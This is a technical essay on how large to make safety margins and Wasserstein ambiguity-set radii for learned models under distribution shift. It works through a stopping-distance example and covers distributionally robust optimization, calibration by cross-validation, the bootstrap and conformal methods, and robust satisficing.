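# How large to make safety margins for learned systems under distribution shift

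## What a safety margin covers and what it costs

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions designers expect a system to face and the conditions it can withstand. A bridge can carry more than its heaviest expected traffic, and an insurer holds more money than it expects to pay out. Developers also add margins to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. They have a particular reason to do so because people use these systems in times and places other than those the data came from. A difference between the conditions that produced the training data and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists medical imaging and the perception systems of self-driving cars among the fields where such shifts can badly degrade performance.

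A larger margin means fewer failures, but it has drawbacks even on days when nothing would have gone wrong. Statisticians, insurance regulators and structural engineers have each developed ways to set its size, using their own terms. Many of these terms describe the same few quantities, so one example can introduce nearly all of them.

### One margin in several notations

Suppose a learned model predicts that a vehicle will need 50 m to stop. The error is the actual distance minus the predicted one. A distribution describes how likely each value of a quantity is. Here the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 m. A mean of 0 means the model is right on average. The standard deviation measures scatter, and in a normal distribution about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

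Only the long stops are dangerous, so the margin needs to cover only one side of the distribution. In a normal distribution, 0.5% of values lie more than 2.576 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 m, that distance is 5.15 m, so a vehicle that keeps 55.15 m clear will stop in time on 99.5% of occasions. This percentage is the margin's coverage, or how often the margin contains what it was meant to contain. The other stops, one in 200, are called exceedances. Choosing the multiplier 2.576 to meet the 0.5% target is an example of calibration, which means setting the number in a rule so that the rule meets a stated target.

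The 5.15 m margin is what insurers call a value-at-risk (VaR), the loss exceeded with only a stated probability over a stated period. Here the loss is extra metres of road, the probability is 0.5% and the period is one stop, whereas insurers normally use a year. VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall, also called tail value-at-risk, measures this by averaging the loss over the worst stated fraction of cases. For the worst 0.5% of stops it is 5.78 m, so stops that exceed the margin do so by 0.63 m on average.

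Structural engineers also express this margin as a safety factor or a reliability index. The safety factor is the ratio of designed strength to expected load, here 55.15 divided by 50, or about 1.10. The reliability index, written β, is the mean margin between strength and load divided by its standard deviation, here 5.15 divided by 2, or 2.58. A table in *Annex C*, a guide to reliability analysis from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, pairs an index of 2.3 with one failure in 100 and an index of 3.1 with one in 1,000. The vehicle's one in 200 falls between these two rates. *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a paper from the American Institute of Steel Construction, instead computes β using the logarithm of the ratio of strength to load, which gives 2.45 for the same vehicle.

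The safety factor leaves out scatter, so two structures with the same factor can differ in how likely they are to fail. Bruce Ellingwood and colleagues give an example in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report of the US National Bureau of Standards. Two concrete roofs have the same allowable stresses and the same design snow load, but one is much heavier than the other. Engineers can estimate a roof's own weight far more precisely than the snow that will fall on it. The heavy roof is therefore less likely to fail, because most of its load is its own weight.

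### When conditions change

If the brakes wear so that every stop takes 1 m longer, and the vehicle still keeps 55.15 m clear, exceedances rise from 0.5% to 1.9%. If instead the brakes are sound but the fleet moves to a rainier region, where the model errs more in both directions and the standard deviation rises to 3 m, exceedances reach 4.3%, although the average prediction is as good as before.

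| | Original conditions | Mean error up 1 m | Standard deviation up to 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedances of the 5.15 m margin | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Reliability index of that margin | 2.58 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Safety factor | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| VaR at 0.5% | 5.15 m | 6.15 m | 7.73 m |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% | 5.78 m | 6.78 m | 8.68 m |
| Wasserstein distance from original | 0 | 1.00 m | 0.80 m |

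The Wasserstein distance in the last row is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*). Worn brakes move every stop by 1 m, so the distance is 1 m. Wider scatter moves a 2 m error to 3 m but leaves an error of zero unchanged, and the average movement is 0.80 m. Wider scatter has the smaller Wasserstein distance but causes more than twice as many exceedances, because the distance averages over all stops, while exceedances depend only on the far end of the distribution.

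The move to a rainier region is a covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but the rule for labelling them is the same. Worn brakes produce an outcome shift, a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, because the same speed on the same road now leads to a longer stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, call this a Y|X shift and trace many cases to variables missing from the data. For instance, medical records often omit diet, exercise and smoking, so patients with identical records may have different rates of disease in different places.

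### The ambiguity set and its radius

A developer who does not know which shift will come can plan for a set of possible shifts. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the developer chooses the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a stated set, called the ambiguity set. Here, that set contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance, called the radius, of a central distribution, which is usually that of the training data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the modeller controls the degree of conservatism by adjusting the radius. With a radius of zero, only the central distribution remains, and DRO reduces to ordinary optimization.

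The margin needed to cover a set of distributions can be much larger than the set's radius, because the radius limits only the average movement. A set of radius 1 m around the original stopping errors contains the worn-brakes distribution, with its 1.9% of exceedances, but also far worse ones. If one stop in 200 lengthened by 200 m and the rest stayed the same, the average movement would still be only 1 m. To hold exceedances to 0.5% under every distribution in the set, the vehicle would need a margin of about 206 m. This is one reason why DRO usually targets average cost, on which a small average movement has a limited effect. When the cost is built from straight-line pieces and the uncertain quantity is unbounded, the worst-case average cost is the average under the central distribution plus the radius times the steepest slope (Guo, 2026, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity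 Sets*).

While a margin covers outcomes, such as individual stops, an ambiguity set's coverage is the probability, over repeated draws of training data, that the set contains the true distribution. Guo treats the centre and radius as separate choices and requires only that the resulting set have the desired coverage. Developers can also tune the radius on held-out data or treat it as a design setting, but *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that these heuristics do not guarantee that the set covers the true distribution.

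### What conservatism buys and costs

Larger margins reduce exceedances. While the original normal distribution holds, a margin of 6.18 m limits them to one stop in 1,000, and 7.44 m limits them to one in 10,000. The extra 1.26 m makes exceedances ten times rarer, but these figures depend heavily on the shape of the bell curve.

Safety margins have several drawbacks. If vehicles are 5 m long and keep 50 m apart, adding a 5.15 m margin to each gap means a lane holds about 9% fewer of them. A vehicle could instead slow down until its predicted stopping distance plus the margin fits within 50 m. If stopping distance grows with the square of speed, it would have to drive about 5% slower. Requiring the full margin would also rule out any road with only 53 m of clear view, even though 93% of stops would fit within that distance. Holding back a system to collect more test data also delays its use.

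In DRO, a safety margin lowers average performance. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) deals with groups of small energy resources that trade electricity as one plant. Its worst-case cost includes a penalty equal to the radius times the plant's sensitivity to the electricity price. A larger radius therefore increases the incentive to reduce the plant's exposure to the market, which protects it against price shifts but lowers its expected profit.

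Regret measures both kinds of mistake on one scale, as the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision for the true distribution. Suppose each metre of margin costs one unit per stop and each metre of overrun costs 200 units. The best margin for the original conditions is then 5.15 m. If the brakes wear and the margin stays the same, the regret is 1.1 units per stop. If the scatter grows to 3 m instead, the regret is 7.0 units. A cautious developer might have chosen 7.73 m in advance, which is the best margin for the wider scatter but costs an extra 1.9 units per stop if the scatter never grows. Better coverage does not necessarily lower regret. In Guo's experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, calibrated ambiguity sets could improve reliability without necessarily leading to better decisions.

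### Three reasons for a margin

The 5.15 m allows only for ordinary scatter. It is enough only if the developer knows the error distribution exactly and that distribution stays the same. These conditions can fail in three separate ways.

Part of the margin covers the uncertainty that comes from having too few samples. If the 2 m standard deviation comes from only 20 test stops, the true figure could easily be 1.6 m or 2.8 m. The standard formula for predicting one new value from a small normal sample raises the margin to 5.86 m. With 2,000 test stops, it falls to 5.16 m. More data of the same sort will remove the need for this part of the margin.

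Distribution shift is a different problem from sampling error, because 2,000 stops on good brakes contain almost no information about worn ones. Li and colleagues note that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. They conclude that DRO in this form protects against overfitting (mistaking accidents of the sample for real patterns) but not against substantial shifts.

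The model may also be wrong from the start. Suppose the errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 m but follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. The 5.15 m margin then fails on about 1% of stops, twice the intended rate, even though the mean margin divided by its standard deviation is still 2.58. Reducing failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 takes nearly 14 m of extra margin, compared with 1.3 m under the normal curve. JCSS cautions that reliability results can be very sensitive to the tail of the distribution, which depends mainly on the type of curve the analyst chose.

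JCSS lists physical variability, measurement error, statistical uncertainty from finite samples, and model uncertainty as separate items, but has no separate entry for changes in the world after the data are collected. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the world has changed or the model was wrong. Liu and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californians and tested it in Puerto Rico, where accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. They attributed 89% of the drop to outcome shift. Adding a variable for how well each person speaks English shrank the drop from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, so most of the apparent change in the world came from leaving that variable out of the data.

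Six views on how large a margin should be differ mainly in which of these three reasons they size it for. On the sampling-error view, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn develop for Wasserstein DRO, the radius should be just large enough for the ambiguity set to have a high probability of containing the distribution that produced the data. On the expected-shift view, the radius should match the largest change between training and use that the developer thinks plausible, regardless of sample size. Regulators can instead fix a tail probability for a whole industry and leave each firm to work out the margin that meets it, as European Union insurance rules do with a 99.5% standard over one year. Writers of structural codes have often matched past practice by measuring the reliability of existing designs that seem satisfactory and calibrating new rules to reproduce it. On the economic view, which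 JCSS's *Target Reliability* sets out for structures, the target should be optimised by weighing the cost of more material against the loss it is expected to prevent. The last view is to add margin to any calculated figure, to allow for errors and events that the calculation omits.

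## Setting the margin from sampling error

The best argument for setting the radius from the data is that probability theory limits how large sampling error is likely to be. The decision that did best on one dataset often does worse on the next, even when both come from the same distribution, because it looked good partly by suiting the accidents of the first sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this the optimizer's curse. These accidents matter less as the sample grows. A developer can choose a confidence level, such as 95%, and use the limit on sampling error to calculate the radius.

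The 5.15 m stopping margin relied on a normal distribution, but a radius based on sampling error works for distributions of many shapes. The developer does not have to pick a factor by judgement, and assumes only that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution and that extreme values are rare enough.

Solving a DRO problem gives the developer a decision and a certificate, which is Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's term for the decision's highest average loss under any distribution in the ambiguity set. If the set contains the true distribution, the decision's true average loss cannot exceed the certificate. A set that contains the true distribution with 95% probability therefore gives a certificate that holds with at least 95% probability.

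The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative measure of distance, does not allow such a statement about continuous distributions. It compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set around a sample must give some probability to each sampled value. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any exact value, so the set never contains it, however large the radius. Wasserstein sets avoid this problem because probability mass can move from the sampled values to nearby ones.

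### The worst case as a penalty on steepness

Write x for the decision, ξ for the uncertain quantity, h(x, ξ) for the cost and ε for the radius. The central distribution gives equal weight to each of the N samples. The DRO problem is then:

minimize over x [ the maximum, over all distributions Q within ε of the sample, of the average of h(x, ξ) under Q ]

The maximum runs over infinitely many distributions, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce it to a finite calculation by duality, which here means replacing a limit with a price. Imagine an opponent who moves the samples to raise the average cost, and whose average movement may not exceed ε. Now drop the limit and charge the opponent λ for each unit of distance. For each sample ξᵢ, the opponent picks the new position ξ that maximizes the cost minus the charge. The worst-case average cost equals:

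minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + the average over all samples of max over ξ of ( h(x, ξ) − λ|ξ − ξᵢ| ) ]

This simplifies when the cost is the largest of several straight-line functions and ξ can take any value. Let L be the steepest slope. If λ is below L, the opponent can push a sample along the steepest line forever and gain more than the charge at every step, so the expression is infinite. If λ is at least L, no move pays for itself and every sample stays where it is. The cheapest price that stops all movement is L, which gives:

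worst-case average cost = average cost over the samples + ε × L

Guo extends the result to centres with unequally weighted points, such as the output of a forecasting model. If ξ has a limited range, the formula gives an upper bound on the worst case and may overstate it.

The opponent may have no single best move. Suppose there is one sample, at zero, and the loss is the amount by which ξ exceeds 1. The formula gives a worst-case average loss equal to the radius ε. If ε is 0.5, moving all the probability mass by 0.5 produces no loss, because ξ stays below 1. Moving 1% of the mass by 50 gives an average loss of 0.49, and moving 0.1% of it by 500 gives 0.499. Moving less mass farther brings the average loss closer to 0.5 without reaching it. The penalty therefore allows for rare, extreme events that no finite sample could rule out.

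In many problems the steepest slope depends on the decision, so the penalty changes what the developer does. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn study an investor who spreads money over ten assets and wants to limit a weighted sum of the average loss and the expected shortfall. With their weights, the penalty is 51ε times the largest share held in any one asset, where ε is the radius. The penalty is therefore 51ε if all the money is in one asset and 5.1ε if the shares are equal. As the radius grows, the best portfolio moves towards equal shares.

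### A stock order that the radius does not change

In the newsvendor problem, a vendor orders newspapers before knowing the demand. Suppose, as Guo does, that each unsold copy costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4. The steepest slope of cost against demand is then 4, whatever the vendor orders. DRO therefore adds 4ε to the cost of every possible order, which does not change which order is cheapest.

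For example, suppose demand over seven days was 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 135.

| Order | Average cost, radius 0 | Worst-case cost, radius 5 | Worst-case cost, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 114.3 |
| 120 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 110.0 |
| 135 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 114.3 |

The vendor orders 120 copies every time and reports a higher cost, so a larger radius adds no extra stock to guard against a rise in demand. In Guo's experiments, seven candidate radii likewise led to identical orders in all 100 groups of validation problems. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this may explain why ordinary averaging does surprisingly well in such problems.

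The result holds only if demand has no upper limit and the Wasserstein distance is of type 1, which weights the mass moved by the distance it moves. If the vendor knows that demand cannot exceed 200, a radius of 200 admits every possible distribution, and the order with the smallest worst-case cost is 160. A type-2 distance, which weights by the squared distance, also raises the order in this example, because missed sales cost more than unsold copies.

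### The radius from measure concentration

To calculate a radius, the developer needs to know how far a sample is likely to lie from the distribution that produced it. Results of this kind belong to a branch of probability called measure concentration. For a quantity with m dimensions and distances ε of up to 1, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bound:

probability that the sample lies at least ε from the true distribution ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(m, 2))

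The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of dimensions and on the tails of the distribution, but not on the sample size. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability β and solving for ε gives the radius:

ε = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2))

Above two dimensions, the radius therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m). The formula for exactly two dimensions is slightly more complicated. The bound also requires light tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values must fall off exponentially. Normal errors meet this condition, but the Student's t errors in the stopping-distance example do not.

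Data become less useful in high dimensions because the samples lie far apart. In three dimensions, 1,000 points can form a grid with ten points along each side, but in ten dimensions a grid of 1,024 points has only two along each side. Turning the sample into a continuous distribution requires spreading mass across these gaps, and closing them takes an enormous number of points.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the radius | Radius left after collecting 100 times more data |
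|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 4 times as much | about 10% |
| 3 | 8 times | 22% |
| 5 | 32 times | 40% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 63% |

Raising the confidence level increases the radius comparatively little, because the failure probability β enters the formula only through a logarithm. In ten dimensions, cutting β from one in 20 to one in 1,000 raises the radius by at most 9%.

High-dimensional problems are easier to handle when the uncertain quantities split into independent parts, such as the disturbances that affect separate robots. For these problems, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build a small ambiguity set for each part and combine them. With more data, the combined set shrinks at the faster rate of its low-dimensional parts. The confidence levels multiply, so ten parts each covered with 99.5% confidence give 95.1%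 for the whole. The guarantee would not hold if a common cause, such as bad weather, made the parts dependent.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the concentration radius in practice and recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. The bound's constants are so conservative that the set excludes the true distribution far less often than the stated β. The certificate can also hold when the set excludes the true distribution, so the developer does not need full coverage. The formula gives the same radius for every dataset of a given size, so it ignores other information in the data.

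### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

The simplest alternative is to choose the radius using held-out data. In tests on a simulated market with ten assets, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn trained on 80% of the samples and validated on the other 20%. They solved the DRO problem on the training data for each candidate radius, then kept the radius whose portfolio had the lowest objective value on the validation data.

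In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into k parts and runs this procedure k times, holding out a different part each time. The developer then averages the k chosen radii and solves the DRO problem once more with that average radius and all the data.

Cross-validation selects a radius that performs well on new data from the same source. It does not guarantee that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, or that the certificate holds with any particular probability. In the ten-asset market, the true cost of the portfolio fell as the radius rose from zero, reached a minimum and then rose again. The certificate became highly reliable only near that minimum, so it could fail too often at a radius chosen for performance. Five-fold cross-validation produced slightly better portfolios and considerably more reliable certificates than a single split, but required five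 times the computation.

In the newsvendor problem with unlimited demand, cross-validation cannot choose a radius because every radius leads to the same order and so the same validation cost.

The bootstrap instead chooses the radius by testing the certificate. The developer draws N samples at random, with replacement, from the original N. About a third of the original samples do not appear in a given resample, and these become its validation data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn made 50 resamples. For each resample and each candidate radius, they solved the DRO problem and checked whether the certificate exceeded the average cost on the validation data. For a target of 90%, they chose the smallest radius that passed this check in at least 45 of the 50 resamples, then solved the problem again with the original data.

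This procedure can choose a radius for the newsvendor, because a larger radius raises the certificate even when the order stays the same. Its confidence level is approximate. In the simulated market, certificates with targets of 75% and 90% held noticeably more often than intended. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suspect that the overlap between resamples biases the choice. The error was in the safe direction here, but there is no proof that it always will be.

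The smallest radius that makes the certificate reliable can be smaller than the smallest radius that covers the true distribution with the same confidence, and Guo shows that it is never larger. However, a radius chosen for its certificate applies to only one cost function and one set of possible decisions, so it has to be recalculated if the investor adds a rule about which assets to hold.

### Profile inference

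Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, also require less than coverage of the whole distribution. They look for the smallest radius at which the truly best decision is plausible, meaning that it is the best one for at least one distribution in the ambiguity set.

Estimating the mean stopping error is a simple example. Shifting every observation by the same amount moves the sample mean to any candidate value with the smallest possible Wasserstein distance, which equals the gap between the candidate and the original sample mean. The radius must therefore cover the gap between the true mean and the sample mean with 95% confidence. If the standard deviation is 2 m, the radius is 1.01 m with 15 test stops and 0.09 m with 2,000.

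For regression, Blanchet and colleagues replace the mean with the coefficients that link inputs to outcomes. At the best coefficients, the model's errors are uncorrelated with the inputs. The procedure has three steps:

1. For a given set of coefficients, calculate how far the sample would have to move for the errors to become uncorrelated with the inputs. This distance is the profile function.
2. Work out how the profile function varies from sample to sample at the true coefficients. No one knows those coefficients, so Blanchet and colleagues derive the distribution that the function approaches in large samples.
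3. Set the radius at the chosen percentile of that distribution, such as the 95th.

For a fixed number of dimensions, the radius typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), much faster than the concentration radius does. This is because the sample only has to be close to some distribution with the right coefficients, and many distributions have those coefficients.

The method also gives a practical formula for the square-root LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients to avoid overfitting. Blanchet and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to DRO, with the size of the penalty equal to the square root of the radius. For d input variables and an error probability α, they recommend a penalty of:

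(π / (π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2d) / √N

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 1,000 observations and α at 5%, the penalty is 0.24 for ten variables and 0.35 for 1,000 variables, so multiplying the number of variables by 100 raises the penalty by less than 50%.

In large samples, the developer gets a set of coefficients that contains, with the chosen confidence, both the DRO solution and the true coefficients. This does not guarantee that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, so it does not protect a different decision that depends on other features of the data. In tests on simulated and real data, the formula performed about as well as cross-validation without refitting the model for each candidate value.

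### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods rank past errors and use the ranking to bound the next one. Guo applies this to developers who face many similar problems, each with its own data and true distribution. The developer first trains a model to predict the distance between the central distribution and the true one from features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data. Then, for each of T separate problems, the developer measures the actual distance and subtracts the predicted one. The developer sorts these differences from smallest to largest, takes the one at position (T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, and adds it to the prediction for the next problem.

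With 99 calibration problems and a 95% target, the correction is the 95th smallest difference. The next problem's difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the correction. This guarantee holds for any number of calibration problems and any shape of the distributions, but with fewer than 19 problems the correction is infinite.

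The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the problems carries no information. Problems that arise one after another in a changing market do not meet this condition, and Guo warns that sorting them into separate groups does not fix it. The 95% is also an average over all problems, so coverage can be lower for a particular kind of problem. Measuring the actual distances requires knowing the true distributions, which are available in simulations but usually not for real data. If the developer uses a substitute measure that understates the distance with probability γ, the guaranteed coverage drops by γ.

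More often, developers use conformal methods to set a threshold on a single error, such as an extra stopping distance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares these thresholds with those from DRO. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the threshold will cover 90% of future errors. A conformal method uses a percentile of the sample above the 90th, roughly the 94th in one version with 1,000 samples. DRO keeps the 90th percentile and adds a radius to it. The comparison uses a type-∞ Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any mass can move instead of the average movement.

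Subtracting the 90th percentile from the conformal threshold converts the conformal correction to a radius. For normal stopping errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, this radius is about 0.5 m. The paper recommends using it as a reference or starting point for choosing a DRO radius, but warns that it is not a certified radius. The conformal method controls only one percentile, whereas a type-∞ set contains the true distribution only if every percentile is off by no more than the radius. No finite radius is large enough for normal errors, because they have no upper limit and every sample has a largest value.

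The paper gives a certified radius for errors that lie within a fixed range and have a known minimum density throughout that range. Developers rarely know that minimum, so they usually tune the radius instead and lose the guarantee.

Conformal thresholds avoid these assumptions, but they can need a lot of data. To cover 99.5% of stops with 95% confidence, the conformal method in the paper that needs the least data requires at least 598 test stops. With exactly 598, the threshold is the longest stop in the sample, and with fewer it is infinite. The normal-distribution formula produced a margin of 5.86 m from 20 stops, so assuming a distribution can replace hundreds of measurements if the assumption is correct.

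### Radii that shrink to zero

Most of these radii shrink as N grows, which limits their use as safety margins. The radii from the concentration formula and from profile inference fall to zero. In the ten-asset market, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that the radii from a single split, cross-validation and the bootstrap all fell roughly in proportion to N^(−1/2). So did the ideal radius, which they found by testing each portfolio against the true distribution. Guo's method for families of problems is a partial exception, because its radius falls only if the distances in the calibration problems fall.

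With 15 test stops, the profile radius for the mean is 1.01 m, so by luck the ambiguity set includes the 1 m shift that worn brakes cause. With 2,000 stops, the radius is 0.09 m and the set excludes that shift. The developer who collected more data therefore has less protection against the same change, which is the problem with shrinking radii that Li and colleagues pointed out.

There is a good case for letting the radius shrink as the sample grows, but it assumes that the training data and the conditions of use share one distribution. Under that assumption, a developer with unlimited data knows the true distribution and needs no allowance for sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, under mild conditions, a suitably shrinking radius leads to the best decision for the true distribution as data accumulate. A radius that stayed large would keep pushing the investor towards equal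 shares, even after the data had clearly shown which assets were better.

A better approach is to add a separate allowance for distribution shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* splits the radius into a part r for sampling error and a part η for distribution shift. Suppose the true training distribution lies within r of the sample with 95% probability, and the conditions of use lie within η of the training distribution. Then the conditions of use lie within r + η of the sample with at least 95% probability. More data reduce r but not η. Adding η to a conformal threshold gives it the same allowance.

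For worn brakes, an η of 1 m raises the margin from 5.15 m to 6.15 m, which is exactly what the vehicle needs to keep exceedances at 0.5%. In a rainier region, where the standard deviation of normally distributed errors grows from 2 m to 3 m, the longest stops lengthen by far more than typical ones, and no finite type-∞ η covers the change. For such cases, the paper offers another measure of shift, which lets a small fraction of the probability mass move any distance.

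Guo proves that when the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the uncertain quantity, and the set contains the true distribution, the regret is at most L times the sum of the radius and the sample's distance from the true distribution. This bound falls to zero as data accumulate if the radius shrinks, but a permanent allowance of η keeps it at or above L × η, even if conditions never change.

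The developer still has to find a value for η. The paper suggests setting η from prior knowledge, estimating it from additional validation data, or treating it as a design setting. The developer cannot estimate η from the original sample, which was collected before the change.

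## Setting the margin from the shift that is expected

The original sample cannot reveal η, so a developer who sets the radius from the expected shift needs information from somewhere else.

*Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2022) centres the ambiguity set on a fitted distribution, such as a normal distribution, instead of on the raw sample. The radius of the set must then cover the error from choosing the wrong type of distribution, as well as the shift and the sampling error. The method needs no samples from the conditions of use, but the developer must know an upper limit on the shift. Li and colleagues add that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible from the training sample alone.

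A Wasserstein radius is at least in the same units as the outcome, so people can discuss how large it should be. A radius of 1 m means the average stopping distance can change by at most 1 m. For a yes-or-no outcome, a radius of 0.1 limits the change in its rate to 10 percentage points. Kimura and Tamano argue that regulators and drug companies can debate a plausible size of drift more easily than an abstract statistical weight (*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, 2026).

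### A bound that includes the shift

Most guarantees for DRO assume no shift, or consider only the worst distribution in the set. In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a bound on regret under the distribution that the system actually meets. It requires the data and the losses to stay within fixed limits, and the loss to change by at most L for each unit of change in the data. With high probability:

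regret of DRO ≤ L × (distance from the conditions of use to the ambiguity set) + penalty + remainder

A larger radius reduces the distance term in the bound, which is zero if the set contains the conditions of use. It also increases the penalty, which is the most that the average loss could rise, anywhere in the set, for the decision that is best under the training distribution. The remainder does not depend on the radius. It combines a sampling error, which shrinks as N^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, with the difference between the lowest achievable average losses before and after the shift.

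Plain training, which minimizes the average loss on the sample, has a similar bound with no penalty. If D is the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and the conditions of use:

regret of plain training ≤ L × D + remainder

DRO therefore appears to exchange part of the shift for a penalty. Li and colleagues give an example in which every training observation has the value z = 1. The developer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. Plain training picks x = 1, which has no loss on the training data. L is 1, and the penalty equals the radius. If the shift is larger than the radius, the part outside the set and the penalty add up to the shift; otherwise only the penalty remains. The sum is the larger of the shift and the radius, so the DRO bound is never lower than the bound for plain training.

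For any radius below 1, DRO picks x = 1, as plain training does, so the two have the same regret. For larger radii, DRO picks x = 0 and ignores z. Li and colleagues set these larger radii aside, but the table includes one of them. Each cell gives the regret, followed by its bound in brackets.

| New value of z | Shift | Plain training | DRO, radius 0.5 | DRO, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.5) | 1 (2) |
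| 2 | 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (2) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) |
| −1 | 2 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) |

With a radius of 0.5, DRO has a worse bound than plain training for the small shift but makes the same decision. With a radius of 2, it makes a better decision for both shifts of size 2, but its bound is no lower. Comparing the bounds would mislead a developer in both cases.

The problem extends beyond this example. With unlimited data, plain training finds the best decision for the training distribution. Moving from that distribution to any other in the ambiguity set raises this decision's average loss by at most the penalty. Moving from there to the conditions of use adds at most L times the remaining distance. The decision from plain training therefore satisfies the DRO bound at every radius, so we cannot use the bound to show that DRO does better.

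The analysis by Iyengar and colleagues gives a better theoretical case for DRO, since it depends on the sensitivity of the best decision rather than that of the most sensitive decision. If the set contains the conditions of use, every distribution in it lies within twice the radius of those conditions. The regret of DRO is then at most twice the radius times the steepest slope of the loss for the decision that is best under the conditions of use. When z moves to −1, the best decision is x = 0, whose loss does not depend on z and therefore has zero slope. DRO with a radius of 2 must then have zero regret, as the table shows. A radius based on the expected shift is therefore most useful when at least one good decision is insensitive to the shift.

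### Fixing a tolerable loss

Robust satisficing, which Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed, replaces the radius with a target. As *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) describes the method, the developer states a tolerable average loss τ, which must be at least the lowest average loss achievable on the sample. The method then finds the decision with the smallest k for which, under every distribution:

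average loss ≤ τ + k × (distance of that distribution from the sample)

The decision's fragility, k, is how quickly its losses can rise above the target τ as conditions move away from the training data. A higher τ allows more decisions, so the lowest possible fragility falls or stays the same.

For the investor with ten assets, fragility is 51 times the largest share held in any one asset. Satisficing therefore spreads the money as evenly as it can while keeping the investor's objective on the sample at or below τ. For convex losses, Li and colleagues report that satisficing and DRO produce the same set of decisions, and that every τ corresponds to some radius. But the developer has to supply τ for satisficing and the radius for DRO, and a firm may know what loss it can tolerate without knowing what Wasserstein distance is plausible.

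Satisficing does not solve the newsvendor's problem, because every order has a fragility of 4 when demand is unlimited. Orders of 110, 120 and 135 are therefore tied at a target of 35. Li and colleagues restricted both satisficing and DRO to normal distributions with different means in their newsvendor simulations, because DRO would otherwise return the same order as plain training.

The bound for satisficing has the same structure as the others:

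regret of satisficing ≤ k × D + (τ − lowest average loss on the sample) + remainder

Since k is never larger than L, satisficing reduces the effect of each unit of shift, whereas DRO removes part of the shift from the bound. In the one-point example, a target of 0.6 leads to x = 0.4. If z moves to 3, the regret is 0.2, compared with 2 for plain training. If z moves only to 1.2, the regret is 0.52, compared with 0.2 for plain training. Satisficing accepts a certain loss under familiar conditions to protect against large changes. Its guarantee loosens as the shift grows, so the developer still needs to estimate the shift to know how large the loss could become.

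Other papers adapt the idea to different settings. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits the loss from each actual outcome rather than the average loss, and the limit depends on how far the outcome is from its prediction. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* introduces a neural-network training method that aims for a target performance on familiar data while minimizing fragility.

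### Known size or known direction

Li and colleagues compare the two methods by giving them the same partial information. Suppose the developer knows how large the shift will be but not how the distribution will change. The developer sets the DRO radius to that size, and sets τ for satisficing to the highest average loss that the decision from plain training could suffer within the same radius. The two penalties are then about equal in large samples, but the satisficing bound also includes k × D. The DRO bound has no such term because the DRO set contains the conditions of use, so the theory favours DRO.

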